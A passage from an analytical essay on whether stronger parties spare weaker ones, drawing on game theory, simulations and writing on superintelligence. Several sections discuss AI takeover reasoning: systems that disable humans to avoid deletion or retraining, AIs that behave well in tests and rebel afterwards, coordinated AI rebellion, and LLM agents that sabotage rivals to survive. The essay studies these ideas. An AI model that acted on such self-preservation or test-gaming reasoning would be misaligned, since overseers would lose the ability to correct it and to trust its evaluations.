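C can punish B for eliminating A only if C finds out about it. A can no longer report it, and B can destroy the evidence. Light from the event may reach a distant observer centuries later, but it passes each place only once, so an observer who isn't looking at that time permanently loses the chance to see it.

Later civilizations must also be able to tell aggression from punishment. Suppose B exploits A, and C then punishes B. If the next civilization, D, sees only that C exploited somebody, it will exploit C in turn. C would gain 1 by punishing B and expect to lose 2δp, so it spares B whenever δp is above 1/2. B can then exploit A without being punished, because the threat that should have deterred B deters C instead.

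Egorov and Sonin's rulers also acquired a record by executing a killer, but they had to do it because he was a danger to them while he lived. A weak civilization with a bad record is no danger to a strong one. The chain therefore works only if observers know why each act took place. D has to know what B did to A and whether A had deserved it. B has a strong incentive to invent a crime for A, which can no longer deny it.

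Finally, C has to count A as someone B could wrong. People destroy ant colonies to build houses without expecting anyone to hold it against them. B might similarly regard A as too simple to matter, and C might agree. Or C might care about creatures that B never thought of as victims.

All five conditions must hold together. A stronger civilization must arrive, follow the rule, learn what happened, judge it correctly and count the victim. The table assumes that these conditions are independent and equally likely, that B doesn't discount the future and that it gains 1 by exploiting A. The last column shows how much B must stand to lose before it spares A.

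| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five | Loss needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 412 |

With the original payoffs, where the loss is 2, even an 80% chance of each is not enough. The argument is much stronger if B risks its whole existence for a small gain.

### Earlier versions and the objections to them

Most people who proposed versions of this idea were thinking about a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex, is about two civilizations a thousand light years apart. A superintelligence awakens in one of them and can't tell whether the other has already produced a stronger one. It can't exchange messages with this possible counterpart in time, so each works out what the other would accept. They agree that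 whichever is stronger will protect the other's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient.

Before they know which is stronger, both can expect to gain from the bargain. With the payoffs above, it gives each of them 2, while exploitation gives 3 or 0 with equal chances, or 1.5 on average. But once one of them discovers that it is the stronger, it can get 3 by breaking the bargain. For a purely selfish player, this is an ordinary commitment problem. The story's answer resembles what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that a player should cooperate because anyone who reasons the same way will make the same choice. This requires no record of past conduct, but it does depend on two minds from different planets reasoning the same way.

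In *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, the pseudonymous Darklight (2017) proposes an argument that people could put to a new superintelligence. The argument is that an older and stronger superintelligence may already dominate the universe. Since humans still exist, the older superintelligence probably has some use for them or at least tolerates them. On this view, a newcomer that harmed humans would be opposing a superintelligence it could not defeat.

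Readers raised several objections:

- The argument proves too much. If the existence of humans shows that the older power wants them alive, the existence of human misery shows that it wants them miserable.
- Nobody knows the older power's values, and the lack of any visible intervention suggests that it is either far away or indifferent.
- Punishment could come too late. A newcomer that enjoyed causing suffering might have billions of years to do so first.
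- Even if the argument worked, it would only keep the newcomer from hurting people, and would not make it pursue their goals.

Darklight answered the point about misery by saying that human life has been improving, and that this trend is a better guide to what the older power wants than the present state of the world. This assumes that the older power is responsible for the improvement.

The argument may also look like Pascal's wager, as Darklight acknowledged, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth pursuing. A standard reply is that different gods might reward opposite conduct. Suppose B thinks that a stronger party will reward mercy with probability h and reward cruelty with probability k. B then spares A only if 2δ(h − k) is at least 1. If B has no idea which is more likely, the two cancel out and the possible judge doesn't affect its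 decision. Darklight suggested weighting each religion by its number of believers, but a reader objected that these numbers have changed drastically through history. A superintelligence could learn even less from them about the values of aliens.

Darklight, who has also simulated unequal agents on a computer, returned to the idea in a 2024 essay, *Why There Is Hope for an Alignment Solution*. The essay names three kinds of stronger party that might exist: advanced aliens, time travellers, and whoever is running the universe if it is a simulation. If each has an independent 50% chance of existing, the chance that at least one exists is 87.5%. To reach the threshold of 1/2, the stronger party must then be at least 57% likely to notice an offence and punish it. The 50% figures are only illustrative. At 10% each, the chance that at least one exists falls to 27%, which is below the threshold even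 if punishment were certain.

The essay adds what Darklight calls superrational signalling, in which a superintelligence that spares people shows distant observers that it cooperates even with the weak. It can't kill everybody now and recreate them when a visitor arrives, because the visitor may already have seen the light from Earth. The observers also want to impress others who may be stronger still, so they retaliate on behalf of victims who can't retaliate themselves.

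The threat of punishment makes mercy a weaker signal of kindness. If a selfish superintelligence spares people because it fears punishment, its mercy doesn't distinguish it from a kind one. Observers can still reward it for its conduct, as the rule requires, but they learn little about how it would treat them if it became the stronger party.

Darklight accepts that cooperation may fail when one side can destroy the other in a single strike that nobody else can see, and that a large gap in power can make such a strike possible. The weaker side most needs protection in that situation.

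### AI systems that may outgrow people

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems rather than aliens or simulators. These systems are about as capable as humans and pursue goals that humans don't share. Today, the company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it, and the law would support the company. The system therefore has a reason to disable humans before they disable it.

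They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. A treaty against attacking would be worthless, because an attack is an attempt to remove the other side from power permanently, and if it succeeded there would be no court left in which to sue.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right raises an obedient AI's payoff under exploitative owners from 0 to 1,500, while the owners get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it only 1,000. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999 to begin with, no division could give the AI at least 1,000 and still leave the owners 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because it leaves them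 worse off. If they expected AI systems to become stronger, they would have the same reason to attack early as a declining state.

Salib and Goldstein recommend letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell people a vaccine, for example, in return for computing power. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

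This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades required, but even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor between one trade and the next. This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. A party that discounts next year's income by 5% would have to trade about 86 times a year. That isn't much for a large economy, but only future trades matter, so a party that has already made thousands of trades will still attack if it expects too few more.

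Peace is also only one of two equilibria, because if each side expects the other to attack, both will. When future trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side will strike first if it thinks there is even a 0.1% chance of being attacked. When trade is worth 10,000, each side keeps the peace unless it thinks an attack is more than 83% likely. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a way for people to show that they intend to trade.

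An AI that spares its customers does so because they are useful. Under the secrecy test from the first section, it would spare them even if nobody could find out what it had done. The protection lasts only as long as they remain useful. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could be a long time, because comparative advantage can make it worthwhile to hire somebody who is worse at every task. Suppose an AI could maintain its own computers, but only by giving up work worth 100 to it. A human who does the job more slowly for 20 saves it 80. But if the AI could produce more than 80 with the energy that keeps the human alive, it would do better without the human.

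They also fix the value of an attack at 5,000 while letting the value of trade grow. An AI that could earn 4 per period alone but only 3 by trading would be like the survivor in the first section's elimination game, and it would be more willing to attack the more patient it was.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights do not restrain an AI so powerful that it needs nothing from people and could fight them without serious losses. Rights could even help a weaker system become that powerful by letting it buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to report how they use their computers. They also oppose giving AI systems a general right to privacy or to copy themselves, since either could make the balance of power harder to judge or quicker to change. These limits resemble the arms ceilings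 that might reassure a declining state, and they must last as long as the AI could otherwise outgrow its need for people.

The chain argument is meant for an AI that is already too powerful for the argument to apply. *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that such an AI should behave well because it can't rule out being in a simulation designed to test it. According to the post, cooperation is the better choice either way, since an AI that rebels will be terminated if it is in a simulation and will face a dangerous conflict if it isn't. The claim about conflict is doubtful for an AI that would easily win. Suppose it would gain 1 by rebelling in reality and lose 2 by failing a test. It then cooperates only if it thinks the chance of a test is at least 1/3.

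This judge is easier to believe in than a distant alien, because people do test AI systems before releasing them. But an AI that learned to recognise the tests could behave well in them and rebel afterwards. It might also be unsure what the tests are for. In the discussion of *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, one reader pointed out that simulators might want an AI that ignores human moral arguments.

The forum post also argues that several AI systems would find it hard to rebel together, because any invitation to join could be part of a test. If each of 20 possible partners has an independent 5% chance of working for the testers, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Unlike in the plot among three nearly equal rulers, uncertainty about allies supports restraint here, because a rebel who invites an informer loses.

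An AI that applied the chain's rule would also examine how humans have treated those weaker than themselves. Salib and Goldstein observe that mistreating animals in factory farms is legal and common. If animals count as victims, humans have a bad record, and the rule meant to protect humans would allow a stronger party to exploit them.

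## Simulated populations of unequal agents that can die

Nobody has observed one civilization deciding whether to spare another, but researchers can simulate thousands of encounters between simple agents, making some stronger than others and letting the unsuccessful ones die, to see which survive. The results seem to conflict, since unequal power destroys cooperation in some populations and helps cooperative agents take over in others.

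Many of these agents play tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the partner did last.

### When the stronger partner gains less from cooperating

In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) model pairs of players who can each pay a cost c to help the other. The strong player's help is worth (1 + α)b and the weak player's (1 − α)b, so α measures how unequal they are. After each round, the pair meets again with probability w, which serves as the discount factor. Players either use tit for tat or always defect, and higher-earning strategies spread through the population.

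The strong player gives a lot and receives little, so it is the first to lose interest. Cooperation between unequal partners can last only if

w > c/((1 − α)b).

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, equal partners need w, the chance of meeting again, to be above 0.4. If α is 0.5, w must be above 0.8, because the strong player earns only 0.1 per round from cooperating while the weak one earns 1.1. If α is 0.6 or more, no value of w is high enough.

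In a second version, players are strong in some relationships and weak in others. This doesn't restore cooperation, because a player using tit for tat responds only to how its current partner has treated it. A player who exploits a weak partner therefore isn't punished for it when it is the weak one in another pair.

Cooperation would be easier to sustain if power could reverse within the same pair. Suppose a coin toss before every round decides which partner is strong. The player who is strong now can expect an average benefit of b in later rounds, so cooperation requires only that w exceed c/b, or 0.4 in the example, however unequal the two are in any one round. Neither would gain by killing the other to prevent the reversal, because a player without a partner earns nothing in this model.

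Colnaghi and colleagues also study the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each wants the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In this game, defecting against weaker partners and playing tit for tat with everybody else wins when w is low, and plain tit for tat wins when w is high. The first strategy is never evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, so rare newcomers with another strategy can always displace it. In both games, the overall rate of cooperation falls as power becomes more unequal.

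### When the cooperators have the power

Majeski's *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004) found the opposite in a simulated world of states. Sixty agents occupy a 20-by-20 grid and play repeatedly with up to four neighbours. They can't move, because states can't. Each outcome adds to or subtracts from an agent's energy. Agents also use energy to stay alive, and use more when the world is crowded. They die when their energy falls below zero or when they reach old age. An agent that reaches 1,000 units of energy splits into two agents with 500 each.

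In the prisoner's dilemma version, two cooperators gain 1 each and two defectors lose 1 each. If only one defects, it gains 3 and the cooperator loses 3. A cooperator with 500 units whose only neighbour was a defector would die within 167 rounds, even if staying alive used up no units.

Majeski started each run with 50 agents that always defect and 10 cooperative ones, and checked whether the cooperators drove the defectors to extinction. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using tit for tat or grim trigger did so every time without any special power. Agents that always cooperate never drove them extinct, so Majeski tried giving them two kinds of power. One was an extra unit of energy from every outcome. The other was the right to refuse to play with a neighbour that had less energy than they did and had defected in three of their last six meetings.

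The table shows how often agents that always cooperate took over the population, in 5 runs without power and 10 runs with each kind of power. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, while in the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the best.

| Game | No special power | Extra energy | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Chicken | 0% | 70% | 100% |
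| Stag hunt | 60% | 60% | 90% |

The right to refuse works because the defectors run out of victims. Left to play one another, they lose energy every time and die out. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes a similar dependence on cooperators. Its population also contains "fighters", but they only redistribute wealth, so without cooperators there is no source of it. However, the takeovers in Majeski's simulation were often fragile. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven that relied on refusal later collapsed into near-universal defection at least once.

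The results differ mainly because different agents hold the power. Colnaghi and colleagues let strong players cooperate or defect, and test whether they go on cooperating. Majeski gives power only to agents that already cooperate, and their extra energy comes with every outcome, so it leaves the gain from defecting unchanged. Majeski's agents can also refuse to deal with a bad partner, which the players in the other model can't do, and the strong ones eliminate defectors this way. His results are therefore good evidence that power helps cooperators defend themselves, but they don't show that a strong agent will spare a weak one.

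### How partner choice makes a partner replaceable

A player that can choose its partners can also replace them. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) uses a mathematical model to calculate how much a player should give up to save a partner's life. If two partners each gain b − c per round and meet again with probability w, a surviving partner is worth (b − c)/(1 − w). With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, that is 20.

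If the player has a 90% chance of finding an equally good replacement, saving the partner is worth only 2. Easy replacement corresponds to a higher M in the first section's elimination game, where M is what the survivor earns after the other is gone.

Saving the partner is worth the full 20 again if the possible replacement is watching and would refuse to cooperate with someone who had let a partner die. Barclay concludes that partner choice usually encourages help that others can see and discourages help that they can't. In earlier experiments he describes, people were less willing to save a cooperative partner when a good alternative was available.

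Majeski's result is less reassuring for weak agents because, in his simulation, only the agent with more energy can refuse to play. A weak agent therefore can't leave a strong one that mistreats it, though the strong one can easily abandon it.

### Unequal incomes and unequal skills

Inequality can also help when nobody can leave. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) analyses a game in which each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, and the total is divided equally among the players. Players can hold back their own money but can't take anyone else's.

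Let e be a player's income and r its productivity, which lies between 1 and 2 when there are two players. With a discount factor of δ, player 1 goes on contributing everything if

δr₂e₂ ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁,

and the same condition applies to player 2 with the subscripts exchanged. The left-hand side reflects what player 1 would lose if player 2 stopped contributing, and the right-hand side what player 1 saves by holding back now. The table applies the condition to the five cases that Hauser and colleagues tested.

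| Incomes of players 1 and 2 | Productivities | Full cooperation possible from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | δ = 0.25 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | δ = 0.75 |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | δ = 0.37 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | δ = 0.23 |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | never |

When the players are equally productive, inequality makes cooperation harder because the poorer player has too little to withhold. At a productivity of 1.6, a player with 80% or more of the income will not cooperate at any discount factor below 1. Inequality helps in the fourth row because the rich player gets back 95% of what it contributes, so it needs little inducement to cooperate. In the last row, the rich player gets back only 65%, and its poor partner can't cover the loss.

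In an online experiment with about 40 pairs of people in each case, the fourth case produced the largest gains, and cooperation quickly broke down in the fifth. A follow-up paper, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), finds that inequality can raise a group's total payoff if the fund's returns grow in proportion to contributions, but lowers it if the group has to reach a threshold before the fund pays out.

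### Avengers and Opportunists

Darklight, one of the writers behind the chain argument, posted an informal simulation online that includes reciprocity, unequal power and death. It is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's points also measure its strength and affect the payoffs. A player dies when its points fall to zero. A player that defects first against a non-aggressor is publicly labelled an aggressor.

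Two strategies matter most. An Opportunist defects against weaker agents and otherwise plays tit for tat, like the successful strategy in the snowdrift game. An Avenger follows grim trigger but also retaliates against agents that have attacked only others.

By default there are 150 players, and 60 of them never strike first against a player who isn't an aggressor. On average, about 15 of these 60 (25%) are still alive at round 200, compared with less than 1% of the other 90. When Darklight started with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survived and no Opportunists did.

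Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes won. It attacks only weaker players, so its victims can do it little harm, and what it gains from one can make it strong enough to attack the next. A player using ordinary grim trigger does nothing until it is attacked itself, and by then the Opportunist may already be stronger. Avengers respond to the first attack, before the Opportunist has grown stronger.

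Darklight also tried a milder punisher called Enforcer, which defects against aggressors in the first round and then plays tit for tat. Enforcer didn't guarantee that the peaceful strategies would win, and Darklight didn't know why. One possible reason is that Enforcer forgives too easily. When it meets a weaker Opportunist, it defects in the first round while the Opportunist cooperates. After that, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other, whereas an Avenger would keep defecting.

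Later versions relaxed the assumption that everybody knows who the aggressors are. In one version, players who cooperate become allies, and attacking a player makes the attacker an enemy of all that player's allies. The results were much the same. Darklight then added false accusations, so that half the time other players mistook the victim of a first strike for the attacker. Opportunists won slightly more often and fewer peaceful players survived, but the peaceful alliance still won the vast majority of runs.

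Darklight's explanation is that aggressive players keep attacking their allies until somebody identifies them. If each attack has an even chance of going undetected, the chance that five in a row go undetected is only about 3%. The risk of detection would be much less of a deterrent to a party that needed only one successful attack.

The simulation supports the limited claim that lasting punishment by third parties can protect peaceful players in at least one world with unequal power and death. Nobody has reviewed it, and Darklight gives averages without saying how many runs they come from or how much the runs varied. Avengers retaliate because Darklight programmed them to, whereas a selfish player might prefer to let others take the risk. The average for all 60 peaceful players doesn't show whether Avengers live longer than those who leave the punishing to them. Even among the peaceful players,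 three out of four died. Darklight has published the code and an interactive version, so others can test whether the result holds with different payoffs.

### Language models in place of fixed strategies

Some recent simulations use AI language models as agents. Each round, the model reads a description of the situation and chooses a move, so nobody has to program a strategy in advance.

In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but the pool is gone for good if they leave less than $12. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 per round. In another version, three "peasants" choose first, and a "king" can then take everything that remains.

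Borah gives detailed results for six models, with five runs of each version. When the agents were equal, five of the six models made the pool last in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o did so in every run, o3 did in two of five, and the other four never did. The newer GPT-5 kept the pool going for only 3.8 rounds on average.

The kings who emptied the pool acted against their own interest. If all four agents take $15 each, they earn 20 per round, or 240 over the whole game. A king who takes everything the peasants leave in the first round earns 25 and then nothing. The collapses are therefore better evidence of poor foresight than of what a calculating ruler would do. In runs where the pool lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little at first and a large share only in the last round, when they had no future earnings to protect. A king in this game can't kill the peasants and live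 on alone.

*The Energy Society* (2026) simulates five agents, built on models of different sizes, that must keep up their energy for 30 rounds or shut down permanently. In the baseline, the three smaller agents always last to the end, while the two larger ones last 14 and 5 rounds on average. In the cooperative setting, 29% of the smallest agent's actions are energy donations, and almost all donations go to the two larger agents. These last longer than in the baseline, but some of the smaller agents now shut down. In the competitive setting, no agent donates.

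Strategies also differed between language models in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents could share energy or attack one another. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when they attacked more.

The rules for elimination can make aggression worthwhile. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes six agents who gather resources for shared projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removes whoever has contributed least, until only two are left. Sabotaging a rival then helps an agent survive as much as contributing more would. An agent in last place has most to gain from sabotaging the one just above it. The others have no immediate reason to attack the weakest agent, because it will be removed next as long as it stays in last place.
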